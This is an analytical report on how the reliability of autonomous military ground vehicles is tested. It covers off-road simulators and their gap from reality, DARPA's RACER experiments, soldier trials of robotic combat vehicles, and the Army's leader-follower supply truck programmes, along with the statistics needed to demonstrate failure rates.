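A road simulator can treat the ground as a hard surface with known grip. Off road, the soil determines how far the wheels sink and how much they slip. Engineers define slip along the direction of travel as

$$S = \frac{r\omega - v}{v}$$

where $r$ is the wheel's radius, $\omega$ its rate of rotation and $v$ the vehicle's speed. A wheel whose rim moves at 6 m/s on a buggy travelling at 5 m/s has a slip of 0.2. In Samak and colleagues' simulator, the force from each tyre follows a curve that runs from zero slip to a peak and then to a steady value. The difficulty is that every soil has its own curve.

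The simulations in *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) used a tyre model that engineers had tuned to measurements on fine-grained dry soil at the Keweenaw Research Center in Michigan. This tuning is a good reason to trust the model on dry soil of that kind, but not on wet clay. The simulations also gave the path planner the vehicle's exact position, with no sensor noise or delay, and let the vehicle drive on unaffected after hitting an obstacle. These simplifications are reasonable for testing a planner, but the results would overestimate how well a whole vehicle performs.

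Vegetation is difficult for autonomous vehicles because a bush can appear solid in lidar data even when a vehicle could push through it. Mississippi State University's simulator, MAVS, has settings for tree species and for the height and density of plants. It also labels every simulated lidar point as trail, vegetation or obstacle, which people would otherwise have to do by hand. An army that trains in Texas and may fight in Estonia needs to test its software among different plants from those it was trained on. *Analysis of LiDAR Configurations on Off-road Semantic Segmentation Performance* (2023) reports using MAVS to train software in one ecosystem and test it in another with different vegetation.

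Samak and colleagues use the simplest lidar model, in which each ray travels until it hits a solid surface and the sensor reports the distance to that surface. A real pulse spreads out, so it may hit several blades of grass and the ground behind them. It can also bounce off dust. A simulator without these effects could show a ditch that grass would hide from a real sensor, or a clear road behind a truck that is raising dust.

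The US Army Engineer Research and Development Center (ERDC) developed the Virtual Autonomous Navigation Environment (VANE) to simulate everything from a vehicle's sensors to its tyres. It grew out of research on detecting roadside bombs and on vehicle mobility. Goodin, George and colleagues (2012) describe how VANE models the sensors, the vehicle's motion and the soil separately, and traces rays through detailed scenery to simulate lidar and satellite navigation. *Modeling and Simulation of Autonomous Vehicular Systems at ERDC* (Song and Gates, 2025) describes a newer laboratory that tests the Army's robotic driving software in virtual terrain, with single vehicles and with teams.

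Armies have long used the NATO Reference Mobility Model to predict how fast a vehicle can cross given terrain. The model was designed for crewed vehicles, so it doesn't account for the quality of sensors and driving software. An autonomous truck that could mechanically cross a meadow at 10 m/s may still crawl because its lidar cannot detect the ground. Army researchers have proposed an extended model that uses VANE to include sensing and software.

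### How closely do simulated runs match real ones?

A simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence because it misses real faults. One that is harder, or wrong in some other way, makes engineers waste time on faults that the real vehicle doesn't have. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of differences between simulation and reality. Only 61 used measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, software behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. This is a weakness because a simulator may produce convincing images and still get the braking wrong.

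A fair comparison between simulated and real driving requires the same software on the same ground. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports an average of 9.8 m/s in simulation and 3.0 to 3.8 m/s on real trails, but the real robot ran a different version of the driving software, tuned for robustness rather than top speed. The difference between the figures therefore does not measure the simulator's error.

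Majhor and Bos (2025) made a more useful comparison in *Performance Characterization of a Point-Cloud-Based Path Planner in Off-Road Terrain*. They simulated 30,000 short off-road trips by a small wheeled robot with 20 different planner settings. They then drove the real robot 30 times, using the settings that had ranked best, typical and worst in simulation. The table shows how long the planner took to find a route.

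| Planner settings | Median time, simulation | Median time, field | Relative to typical, simulation | Relative to typical, field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 12 s | 0.8 s | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Typical | 45 s | 2.9 s | 1 | 1 |
| Worst | 200 s | 16 s | 4.4 | 5.5 |

The simulator predicted the ratios well but the actual times badly, and the detours show the same pattern. In simulation, the robot's median detour with the best settings was 0.66 times as long as with the typical settings, and in the field it was 0.60 times as long. But the detours were far longer in the field, at 38.8 m compared with 4.6 m on trips of about 35 m. One likely reason is that, to avoid damaging the real robot, the researchers let it tilt sideways by only about 9 degrees, compared with 30 in simulation.

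Majhor and Bos go too far in concluding that small validation campaigns can replace extensive field testing. Planning time depends mainly on the computer and the size of the map, so the close match in the table is almost no evidence that the simulator models soil or grip correctly. The robot also had a map made in advance and centimetre-level satellite positioning, which a military vehicle may not have. Above all, the robot completed all 30 field trips, so the trial could not show whether the simulator predicts failures. Thirty successes out of 30 are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 9.5 per cent, nearly five times the 2 per cent in simulation.

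In *TADPO* (2026), driving software trained entirely in a simulator steered a real two-ton off-road vehicle without retraining. The simulator was evidently realistic enough for training, but this does not mean that the vehicle would fail equally often in simulation and in the real world.

Simulation is therefore most convincing when testers use it to compare versions. If version B hits more simulated ditches than version A, engineers should find out why before anyone drives version B. But simulated miles should not count towards the 3,860 failure-free miles of a demonstration test.

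### Stand-in vehicles

After simulation, engineers can install the driving software on a cheaper vehicle that they already understand before moving it to the final one. The Department of Defense calls such a vehicle a surrogate. In its aviation example, software moves from simulated physics to small drones, then to a modified fighter, and finally to the operational aircraft. A ground programme might go from a one-fifth-scale truck to a buggy and then to a heavy cargo truck.

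Surrogates are good for finding software crashes, bad maps and poor route choices, but are less useful for testing anything that depends on size or weight. A lidar mounted at 0.5 m can detect a strip of a ditch's far wall only a quarter as large as one mounted at 2 m can, according to the ditch visibility formula given earlier. A small truck could therefore miss ditches that the full-size truck would detect. The full-size truck is heavier, may take longer to stop and could roll over on a slope that the small one crosses easily.

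### Recording why the software acted

When a vehicle stops at the edge of tall grass, a video doesn't show why. Cognitive instrumentation, as the Department of Defense calls it, records the sensor readings, the map the software built, the paths it evaluated and the reason it chose one. With those records, testers can tell whether the cause was a coding error, a poor algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor.

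Sender and colleagues' buggy shows why this helps. Its software gave each patch of ground "votes" for being an obstacle. The team plotted the votes during one rerun and saw them pile up on a tree's shadow, which explained the detour. The same records showed that the loop had a second cause. The point the buggy was steering towards had ended up on its left, and the buggy could drive only at a constant speed, so it circled. Retraining the vision software would have fixed only the first problem.

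These recordings are huge, and they don't fully explain a neural network's behaviour, because its internal numbers have no plain meaning. Testers also need access to the software's internals. The department recommends open interfaces with built-in connections for test equipment, and warns that contracts may have to guarantee access to the software for simulation. If a programme doesn't arrange access before testing begins, the manufacturer may treat the records as a trade secret.

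### Accreditation, and what nobody thought to model

The Pentagon's rules for approving simulations, DoD Instruction 5000.61, separate three steps. Verification checks that the program does what its designers specified. Validation measures how well it represents the real world for a particular use. Accreditation is the official decision to accept it for that use. On the evidence above, an official could reasonably accept Majhor and Bos's simulator for ranking planner settings, but not for predicting failure rates.

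The Department of Defense recommends government-owned simulators, so that the developer's interests do not shape the results, and prefers to run the vehicle's actual software in them. It also wants testers to compare the spread of simulated and live results as well as the averages, because a simulator could match the average stopping distance and still miss the occasional long slide that puts a truck in a ditch. A simulator's approval needs review whenever the vehicle, the software or the intended terrain changes.

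Even a properly accredited simulator contains only what people put into it. Suppose one real ditch in 100 holds water that confuses the lidar, but every simulated ditch is dry. A million perfect simulated crossings would not expose this problem, and they might make everyone more confident. Automatic domain randomisation varies light, weather, terrain and sensor noise to produce scenes that no tester would have written by hand, but people still choose which quantities vary and how far. Sender and colleagues' program worked on flat ground, so it could not have found a weakness with ditches.

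Proving grounds have a milder form of the same limitation. Their mud and dust are real, so the test doesn't depend on anyone modeling them correctly, but someone still chooses the course, season and obstacles. Engineers can now simulate the leaves that blew around one robot's lidar and the creek that put a false ditch on the RACER buggy's map, but they discovered both problems only by driving in the field.

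For this reason the department also recommends experiments with no pass mark, in which testers run an immature vehicle in realistic conditions to see what happens. It expects many autonomous systems to need further testing after units receive them, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very rare.

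## What have off-road experiments and soldier trials found?

Since 2021, American research teams have sent self-driving vehicles across hundreds of miles of rough terrain, and soldiers have used robotic vehicles in mock battles. The vehicles have clearly become faster. Public accounts give speeds, distances and soldiers' opinions but almost never a failure rate, so it is mostly unknown how often the vehicles fail.

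### RACER, experiment by experiment

When DARPA (2020) announced its off-road programme, RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency), it described military robots as too slow for complex terrain and not "autonomously reliable". Vehicles running earlier Pentagon software had averaged no more than 2.5 m/s (5.6 mph) on such terrain, according to DARPA's *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* (2020), a call for research on simulators. RACER aimed to improve the software until only the sensors, the vehicle's mechanics and safety limited its speed. Stuart Young, who managed the programme, said in AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles* that the vehicles should at least keep up with an M1 Abrams tank, which he estimated to average about 28 km/h (17 mph) off road.

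Teams from Carnegie Mellon University, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and the University of Washington all used the same vehicle, a Polaris RZR buggy that recorded four terabytes of sensor data an hour (DARPA, 2022). Because the hardware was identical, differences in performance came mainly from the software. DARPA gave the teams data from similar terrain but never from the test courses, so they could not tune their software to the courses.

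The table shows what DARPA and the news site HSToday reported for three of the experiments. The mileage for the first experiment is the number of runs multiplied by their approximate length.

| Experiment | Place and date | Runs | Miles | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fort Irwin, California, March–April 2022 | more than 40 | about 80 | just under 20 mph |
| 3 | Fort Irwin, March 2023 | more than 55 | 246 | about 25 mph |
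| 4 | Texas, late 2023 | more than 30 | more than 150 | 30 mph |

The first experiment used six desert courses with rocks, bushes and ditches, some of which could disable a vehicle. DARPA's *RACER's Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022) reports that the teams' biggest difficulty was recognising and avoiding obstacles at higher speeds. For the second experiment, in September 2022, DARPA moved to Camp Roberts in California, where larger and steeper hills would test control on slippery descents and require longer-range planning.

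In the third experiment, some buggies drove with nobody aboard for the first time, while a safety operator watched from a chase vehicle. The fleet of 12 covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours, an average of 10 mph, or 4.5 m/s. That is nearly twice the earlier limit of 2.5 m/s but much slower than Young's tank. The runs were supposedly about four to 11 miles long but averaged no more than 4.5 miles, so most must have been near the short end.

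The fourth experiment is the strongest public evidence from RACER. Two teams, led by the University of Washington and JPL, sent buggies with no one aboard across 15 square miles of Texas military training land with trees, creeks and partly hidden ditches. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) reports that neither team had driven there before, seen sensor data from the area or practised on arrival. DARPA says the results at night were equivalent to those by day, but gives no figures for either. It had asked for speeds to double from the first phase to the second, but the top speed of 30 mph doesn't show whether the average rose that much.

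The Texas experiment also introduced a 12-ton tracked vehicle, about the size of a future robotic fighting vehicle. It drove more than 30 miles in a route-following mode, mainly to test basic control and collect data. The drive provides useful evidence about the tracks and steering, but not about whether the software could choose a safe path.

### The missing intervention figures

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *New machine autonomy to enable military unmanned ground vehicles* describes fewer interventions and higher speeds as DARPA's aims for the second phase, for which the University of Washington's contract grew to $23.1 million. However, DARPA's announcements of the experiments give neither a numerical target for interventions nor a count of them. They also report the runs that teams completed, but not how many they attempted.

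Even if no vehicle needed help in the 150 miles in Texas, that would show, at 80 per cent confidence, only that the vehicles averaged at least 93 miles between interventions. Two teams with different software shared the driving, so if they split it equally, the figure for each would be about 47 miles. Both figures are far below the 2,400 miles required of the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, although that requirement is for miles between mission failures, not interventions.

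Published research is more informative about what limited the vehicles. *RoadRunner M&M* (2024) reports that JPL's software, X-Racer, took about half a second to turn sensor data into a map of passable ground, and that this delay limited the buggy's safe speed. By the off-road stopping formula used earlier, a buggy travelling at 30 mph with a half-second reaction time needs about 23 m to stop. X-Racer was accurate near the vehicle but less so further away, and in *RoadRunner* (2024) a neural network identified hazards beyond 25 m better than X-Racer did. The stopping distance at 30 mph was therefore only slightly shorter than the distance at which X-Racer became noticeably less accurate.

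*FLINT* (2026) reports interventions for a different off-road vehicle, comparing software that learned from the robot's own experience with software trained on human-labelled images. The best self-taught version drove itself for 99.0 per cent of its trial, compared with 96.3 per cent and seven interventions for the human-trained one. Another self-taught version had the longest stretch without help, 809.9 m in 21.9 minutes. The percentages don't measure speed, and that stretch averaged about 0.6 m/s, slower than a walk and less than a seventh of the average speed in RACER's third experiment.

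The human-trained software had scored best on a standard set of recorded images, so the usual desk test did not identify the best software. Studies also count interventions differently. *FLINT* counts every time the operator switched off self-driving, whatever the reason, while Han and colleagues count only the times when a safety operator had to make a manoeuvre because the vehicle had made a poor or dangerous decision. In one set of seven results, their buggy never needed more than one such intervention, which is too few to show which method was best. They therefore also measured course time and the number of ditches the buggy detected that did not exist. These false detections matter because a buggy may have to slow from 7–10 m/s to 1–3 m/s to cross a ditch safely.

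Some impressive drives test only part of the software. In the physical trials that *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* describes, a full-size Polaris military buggy already had a three-dimensional map of the terrain and obstacles. Its only sensor was a satellite and inertial positioning unit accurate to within a few centimetres. Such a trial can show that the controller handles rough ground at speed, but not that the vehicle would detect a ditch by itself or keep going if an enemy jammed its satellite signal.

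### Can the software learn new terrain in a day?

Young says that retraining a model for new terrain, which normally takes weeks, can now take a day. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) calls the perception software the program's most significant accomplishment, but gives no measurements to support this. It also doesn't specify the terrain, the number of vehicles or the failure rates before and after retraining.

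The claim is plausible, because a vehicle can label much of its own training data. For example, if its cameras record a dark patch 40 m ahead and its lidar later measures a ditch there from close range, the software can label the patch in the earlier image as a ditch and learn to recognise the next one sooner. RoadRunner's network learned in roughly this way. No person has to label thousands of pictures, so most of the remaining work is driving and computing. However, Young told AFCEA that RACER would never have enough data to cover everything a vehicle might meet off road. He gave the example of barbed-wire fences, for which the software had no category.

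Showing that the retrained model is reliable would take longer than a day, since even the shortest demonstration test described earlier would occupy ten vehicles for about four days. Measuring the effect of retraining would have been quicker. DARPA could have run the vehicles on unseen courses on arrival, retrained the software for a day, and then run the original and retrained versions on fresh courses in the same area. The Texas experiment met most of the conditions for this test, since the teams arrived without local data and could improve their software only on site, but DARPA has not published a before-and-after result from it.

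### RACER's last events, with soldiers

In October 2025, soldiers from the 36th Engineer Brigade used RACER's heavy vehicle at Fort Hood, Texas, to tow or carry a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. The next month, soldiers from the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment used the buggies for reconnaissance in a mock battle at Fort Irwin, where DARPA also held RACER's eighth and last experiment. A sergeant said the system was working very well for the unit's needs.

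These events show that soldiers could give the vehicles useful jobs. DARPA does not report mileage, failures or interventions for either event, although it states that vehicles in the final events crossed complex terrain without human intervention. Young described using the vehicles to replace scouts who would otherwise go 12 or 15 km into enemy territory. A buggy that failed every 50 miles (80 km) on average would complete a 15 km outward trip about 83 per cent of the time, so a vehicle far too unreliable for routine use could easily complete a few trips.

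### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

In the U.S. Army's first large Robotic Combat Vehicle experiment, at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, soldiers tried reconnaissance with small groups of prototypes controlled from crewed vehicles. The Army's *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* describes plans for a third party to evaluate the crews and robots, which is better than leaving that job to the developer. The Army concluded that the robots could extend a unit's reach once dependable control links, stabilised sensors and weapons, and autonomous movement had matured. It also found that a two-person crew could move, shoot and communicate, but that long operations were too mentally demanding for it.

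The second experiment, at Fort Hood in July and August 2022, was three times as large. The 1st Squadron, 7th Cavalry divided 12 light and medium prototypes and six control vehicles among four platoons. Over about five weeks, its soldiers trained on the equipment and then carried out reconnaissance and security missions against another cavalry unit in heat and dust. An Army-written account, MilitarySpot's *Soldiers Stress Test the Robotic Combat Vehicles* (2022), describes the aim as exposing the prototypes' weaknesses before the Army fielded a final version, possibly in 2028.

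The U.S. Army's *Cavalry troopers explore future of robotics at Fort Hood* reports that Army engineers and technicians attended the experiment to collect the soldiers' opinions, and that a government specialist kept the robots' communications network running. Such support is sensible for an experiment, but an ordinary unit would have to manage without it. If a technician restores a lost link within minutes, soldiers may remember a short delay in a situation where a unit on its own would have abandoned the vehicle.

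The Army collected both numerical data and opinions at Fort Hood, but its public accounts give no mileage or failure rate. They report that soldiers were starting to feel comfortable sending robots on risky reconnaissance, and that some thought robots could free crews for other jobs. Comfort matters because soldiers won't use a robot they distrust, but it can grow while the robot is still failing often. A trial of this size could have produced a useful reliability figure. If each of the 12 prototypes had driven 20 miles a day for 20 days, the fleet would have covered 4,800 miles, enough to test a 2,400-mile requirement if almost nothing failed. With many failures, which are usual for prototypes, the same miles would have given engineers a good starting point for a growth curve.

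Soldiers also used related robots in Germany that summer. *US Army tests ground robotics in multinational exercise* (Aliotta, 2022) describes troops learning to operate an experimental Project Origin vehicle at Hohenfels, during an exercise with 5,600 participants from more than ten countries. The robots carried different equipment depending on the situation. An exercise like this can show whether a robot fits into a busy multinational force, but it may leave little time to investigate each breakdown.

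The Army then replaced the programme's planned light, medium and heavy versions with one common chassis. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) reports that four competing teams were due to deliver prototypes in late summer 2024. In May 2025, a general told staff that the Army expected to stop work on the programme, according to Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*. The news came just before a planned contract award and within a day or so of a wider Army reorganisation.

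IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy* attributes the Army's decision to cancel the Robotic Combat Vehicle to complexity and rising costs. By August 2025 the Army was pursuing a successor based on commercial vehicles and costing no more than $650,000 each. Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army's Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle* reports that Senator Susan Collins called the cancellation "a real mistake". Neither side based its published argument on a measured failure rate, so the cancellation is weak evidence about how reliable the prototypes were.

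### Self-driving squad vehicles

The Army's 2024 assessment of commercial off-road software was more critical than the findings of any of its soldier trials. Forterra, Kodiak Robotics and Overland AI were working with the Army at the time. Major General Glenn Dean, then in charge of the Army's ground combat programmes, told Defense News that industry was "nowhere near where people think" in off-road autonomy. He added that the evaluations had so far taken place on trails and unimproved roads, which are easier than open country.

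Both this account and RACER's results could be right, although they seem to conflict because Overland AI had been part of the University of Washington's team in the Texas experiment a year earlier. DARPA wanted to know how fast the best research software could cross difficult ground, while Dean had to judge whether a product was nearly ready for soldiers. Software that completes a five-mile run at 30 mph might impress DARPA but worry Dean if it needs rescuing every 20 miles. Without intervention counts from either event, outsiders cannot tell whether these different aims explain the apparent conflict.

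In 2025, the Army gave Overland AI, Forterra and Scout AI contracts worth $15.5 million in total to make the Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light troop carrier, drive itself. Soldiers were due to evaluate the prototypes on relevant missions in May 2026. Stephanie Bonk, Overland AI's president, told Defense News that the company was working on driving in places where a vehicle couldn't rely on satellite navigation, maps or good communications. A soldier evaluation could test progress toward that goal by recording how far the vehicles drove under each condition and how often soldiers had to help. The results of the May evaluation have not been widely reported.

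*USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles* (Seck, 2026) describes a first-of-its-kind Marine Corps production contract for fully autonomous ground vehicles. The contract shows that the Marine Corps thinks the vehicles are worth buying, but it doesn't establish how reliable they are, because a customer may accept frequent failures if the vehicles are cheap or the alternative is to risk a crew.

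### The trials of 2026

Most of the 2026 events tried ground robots together with drones and other new equipment. In August, Project Sandhills 2.0 at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, used autonomous trucks, robotic breaching equipment, mine detectors and drone swarms to get troops through a defended obstacle. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that soldiers and industry partners collected feedback. Involving company staff speeds up repairs and improvements but makes it harder to judge how an ordinary unit would cope without them. The published findings describe what the equipment might do for a brigade, but do not include the trucks' mileage or failures.

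*ARX Robotics validates GEREON autonomous fleet in major US Army trials* (Singsit, 2026) describes robots from the company's British arm at Project Convergence Capstone 6, the largest experiment so far in the Army's modernisation campaign. It reports that ARX successfully demonstrated the robots' "operational potential". This is a claim about what the robots could become, so it can't be used to estimate how many would finish a week of supply runs. In November, the Army held a live-fire demonstration in Germany that combined uncrewed ground vehicles with drone strikes and existing missiles to evaluate options for future units (Singsit, 2026, *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*).

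The GroundBreaker 1 demonstration, planned for mid-October at Camp Grafton, North Dakota, was meant to help the Pentagon choose products. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* describes a call for complete robots that could do at least one of several jobs, such as reconnaissance, carrying supplies or evacuating casualties. Service members would operate some of the robots in realistic field conditions and comment on how usable and effective they were. Vendors whose robots showed "high tactical value and technical maturity" could then be invited to bid for prototype work.

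The organisers listed autonomous obstacle avoidance only as a desired capability, so a robot might succeed at GroundBreaker more because of good remote control than good driving software. Robots doing different jobs would also be hard to rank, because a supply carrier and a bomb-disposal robot need different kinds of reliability. No results had been widely reported by early December.

*US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Army also plans to try supply-hauling robots in the cold at Camp Ripley, Minnesota. This would usefully add to trials in Texas and the Mojave Desert. Snow can hide the ground much as tall grass does, and cold shortens battery life, so testers should record navigation failures separately from power failures.

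### What a demonstration can show about reliability

A demonstration shows that a vehicle can do a task, whereas a test requires the organisers to decide beforehand what counts as success, how many attempts the vehicle gets and who scores them, and then to report every attempt. (The statistical demonstration test of a fixed version is a test in this sense, despite its name.) By this standard, RACER's experiments were partly tests, because DARPA set the courses and kept them hidden, but the published results are closer to those of a demonstration.

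A good demonstration can settle whether something is possible, and one with soldiers can also reveal problems that engineers wouldn't look for, without covering many miles. Before Texas, it was reasonable to doubt that an empty buggy could cross several miles of unfamiliar, wooded ground at useful speed, and a single fair trial would have been enough to settle the question. At Fort Carson, working with soldiers revealed the mental load on the two-person crews.

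Reliability does require them. A vehicle that fails every 50 miles on average has a 90 per cent chance of completing a five-mile run without trouble. Thirty successful runs in a row would be much better evidence of reliability, because this vehicle would have only about a 5 per cent chance of completing them all. But in the nine-truck convoy considered earlier, followers with the same average would have about 18 failures between them in 100 miles. An audience could therefore watch a morning of successful five-mile runs without learning that the vehicle was useless for that convoy.

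The evidence is even weaker when developers choose which attempts to show. If a vehicle completes a mission half the time, a developer who makes three attempts has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success to film. The developer can mislead a buyer without lying, for example by treating the first two attempts as rehearsals. A vehicle would have to complete 16 missions in a row, with every attempt counted, to show with 80 per cent confidence that it completes at least nine in ten.

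Small events also miss problems that appear only when a unit has many robots. Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, two retired soldiers whose analysis Oliverio describes, argue that autonomy will change how a brigade fights only when the brigade has enough systems doing enough missions. A developer's engineer can stand next to each robot when there are three, but a brigade with 100 needs its own mechanics, spare parts and operators.

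Armies could get much better evidence from the trials they already run by logging every mile, attempted mission and intervention, and each time a company engineer helped. The notice for the *Robotic Operation for Autonomous Delivery and Sustainment Roads Prize Challenge*, which concerns driverless delivery on roads and tracks, already asks competitors to increase the mean miles between disengagements. The Army's next good opportunity off road is its autonomous breaching programme. John (2026), in *U.S. Army selects four contractors for Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability*, reports that Caterpillar, Forterra, IDV USA and Overland AI will take part in demonstrations, followed by an assessment with a unit in early 2027. The Army plans to use the unit's feedback in its production decision. If it also publishes how many breaches the robots attempted and completed, and how often someone had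 to rescue them, outsiders will be able to judge that decision.

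## How far have autonomous supply trucks got?

Supply trucks have the longest public record of any autonomous military ground vehicle. The US Army had written requirements for self-driving convoy trucks by 2015. It let a working transport company train with the trucks for several years, and chose a manufacturer for the production version in 2026. In early December 2026, ordinary units were still waiting for the trucks.

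### How a follower keeps its place

In a leader-follower convoy, the lead truck records its route as a trail of points, which Army Times compares to breadcrumbs, and each follower steers through them. A follower that only aimed at the truck ahead would copy that truck's errors and add its own. If every truck drifted 9 inches (23 cm) to the left of the one in front, the fourth follower would be 3 feet off the leader's track and the ninth nearly 7 feet. That could be disastrous on a road where engineers have cleared mines from only a narrow lane. Alberto Lacaze, co-founder of Robotic Research, which made the Army's kits, says in GPS World's *Developing systems to automate moving groups of trucks* that every truck should stay within one tyre width of the leader's tracks.

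Jamming by the enemy or by the Army itself can make satellite navigation fail, so each truck estimates its position from inertial sensors, its speed over the ground and a compass. It also uses lidar to build a three-dimensional map of its surroundings and shares the map with the rest of the convoy. If its position estimate becomes too poor, it can still track the truck ahead and accept larger errors.

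NDIA's *What is The Correct Level of Autonomy?* (2015), a set of slides from a defence industry conference, gives the Army's early requirements. Follower trucks had to stay within 9 inches of the leader's path, with gaps of 10 to 150 m, at speeds of 3 to 55 mph. They also had to avoid obstacles and return to their place afterwards. A truck takes about six seconds to cross a 150 m gap at 55 mph and nearly two minutes at 3 mph. A person or animal could step into the road in that time, so each follower has to watch for obstacles even though the leader has just passed safely.

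A follower that loses its link to the leader has to make a controlled stop. The slides give an example of a convoy with nine cargo trucks in three groups, each with a crewed leader and two followers, protected by six gun trucks and a command vehicle. A bomb damages the first follower, and the one behind it loses the leader's signal and stops. The leader drives out of danger with a gun truck, while the vehicles behind halt and the other gun trucks form a defensive perimeter. Nobody needs rescuing from the damaged truck. Once the area is secure, the commander assigns the undamaged follower to another group, and soldiers hitch the damaged truck to the last follower for towing.

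This convoy carries 27 soldiers. With two soldiers in every cargo truck it would carry 39, so the kits keep 12 people, or 31 per cent, off the road. The reduction is limited because 21 of the remaining 27 ride in the gun trucks and the command vehicle.

RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020) warns that if one truck stops at an obstacle it cannot handle, the whole convoy becomes vulnerable. RAND recommended that the Army start by keeping one soldier in each following truck to monitor the software and take over when necessary. That would put 28 per cent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice, which is about three-quarters of the 37 per cent reduction possible with unmanned following trucks. RAND judged the version with one soldier ready for cities and highways in 2020, but thought unmanned following trucks were several years away even on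 highways.

The 2015 requirements also included a minimum of 15,000 miles between system aborts, more than six times the miles between mission failures required of the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle. If the kits just met this figure, the nine-follower convoy considered earlier would complete 100 miles without an abort 94 per cent of the time. Testers would need to run about 24,100 miles without an abort to demonstrate the figure with 80 per cent confidence.

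### 55,000 miles by 2017

One early trial covered more than twice that distance. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Lockheed Martin Tests Autonomous System for Military Convoys* (2017) reports that Lockheed Martin's Autonomous Mobility Appliqué System, a kit for existing military trucks, had logged more than 55,000 miles at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri, and Fort Bliss, Texas. Soldiers and company staff spent several months on the trial. According to GCN, a technology news site, the trucks dealt with oncoming traffic, rights of way, barriers, pedestrians and route changes. Most of the description concerns convoys with a human leader, but the trial also included fully autonomous trucks.

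A Lockheed Martin director concluded that the system was ready to move towards widespread fielding. The 55,000 miles driven would have been enough to show, with more than 80 per cent confidence, that the kit met the 15,000-mile requirement if one fixed version had driven them all with no more than one abort. But the published accounts don't give the number of aborts or interventions. They also don't separate the miles the trucks drove by themselves from those where the kit only warned or assisted a human driver.

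### Expedient Leader-Follower at Fort Polk

In 2017, Army officials proposed a seven-year plan to buy leader-follower kits for heavy trucks. *Application of Expedient Leader-Follower Technology to an Infantry Brigade Combat Team* (Bobzin, Leichty and Winkler, 2019) reports that the Army's Chief of Staff rejected the plan and asked for something "good enough, fast enough, cheap enough" that soldiers could have within 36 months. The Army approved the resulting programme, Expedient Leader-Follower, that May. A kit cost about a quarter as much as a new Joint Light Tactical Vehicle. The Army was interested in capacity as well as safety, because an infantry brigade could move only 58 per cent of its people and equipment at once.

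The Army largely met this first deadline. Its contract with Oshkosh was for kits on 70 Palletized Load System trucks, with options for up to 150, according to Defense Daily's *Oshkosh Receives $49 Million To Automate Army Loading Trucks*. By autumn 2021, 80 trucks had kits, including the 41st Transportation Company's 60 at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Tadjdeh (2022), in *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology*, reports that the company's soldiers had trained on the equipment more than two years earlier. The year-long operational trial was planned to start in December 2019 but started in September 2020.

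Accounts differ on how many trucks followed each leader. Army Times describes one crewed vehicle and nine followers as typical. Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton (2021), in *The Future is now at JRTC*, say the company trained with four followers per leader and that nine was a goal for the 2030s. Their figure is more credible because Johnson commanded the company. They also claim the trucks could drive on any surface and in any conditions as if each had a full crew, but give no supporting data.

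Soldiers in a transport company trained with the trucks for three to five days a month and gave the developers feedback. When they asked for grid lines on the cameras used for remote driving, engineers added them within 90 days. Engineers also enabled trucks to form a column on command and convoys to reverse with trailers without a soldier climbing out to set a locking pin. Because the trucks did only what the leader did, they could not stop at stop signs or turn left by themselves, which made them unsuitable for towns.

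Johnson and colleagues describe a team at Fort Polk that collected data during the trial to work out how doctrine and training should change. Neither they nor the news reports give a failure rate. By September 2021, the soldiers' convoys had covered at least 2,000 miles under robotic control, or about 33 miles for each of the 60 trucks. Even if that figure counts the distance each convoy travelled and every convoy had four followers, the followers would have driven only about 8,000 miles in total, a third of the distance needed to meet the 15,000-mile requirement. The Army added more than 3,000 miles at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona, that autumn, but split them between two software versions and three vehicle types.

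The software changed every 90 days, which made evidence harder to build up. *Lead, follow, or let the truck follow for you* (Wakefield, 2021) reported in April 2021 that the next version was in safety testing at Aberdeen Proving Ground. Lacaze told GPS World that government testers asked for hundreds of thousands of miles after software changes, and he called approval the remaining bottleneck. As a supplier he had an interest in easier approval, but the problem is real, because driving 200,000 miles within one 90-day cycle would have required each of the 60 trucks to average 37 miles a day.

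### Why the Army started again

In 2021, an Army official expected the trucks to be ready for production soon, according to Defense Daily's *Army Leader-Follower Program Heading For Large Exercise; Nearing Production Readiness*. The Army planned to have six companies of 60 trucks, all with kits. A Robotic Research executive said in early 2022 that the basic software needed little more work before deployment, but the sensors still had to be made tougher. The Army's project officer listed greater reliability among the remaining tasks.

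The Army closed the programme in 2023. Breaking Defense reports that the Army paid Oshkosh and Robotic Research to wind down the work and return the trucks to ordinary use without their kits. Robotic Research had received $53.1 million over five years. Instead of developing its own technology, the Army wanted to buy it through the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with commercial companies. It asked for companies that could convert up to six vehicles within 12 months of a contract and 50 or more within 30 months.

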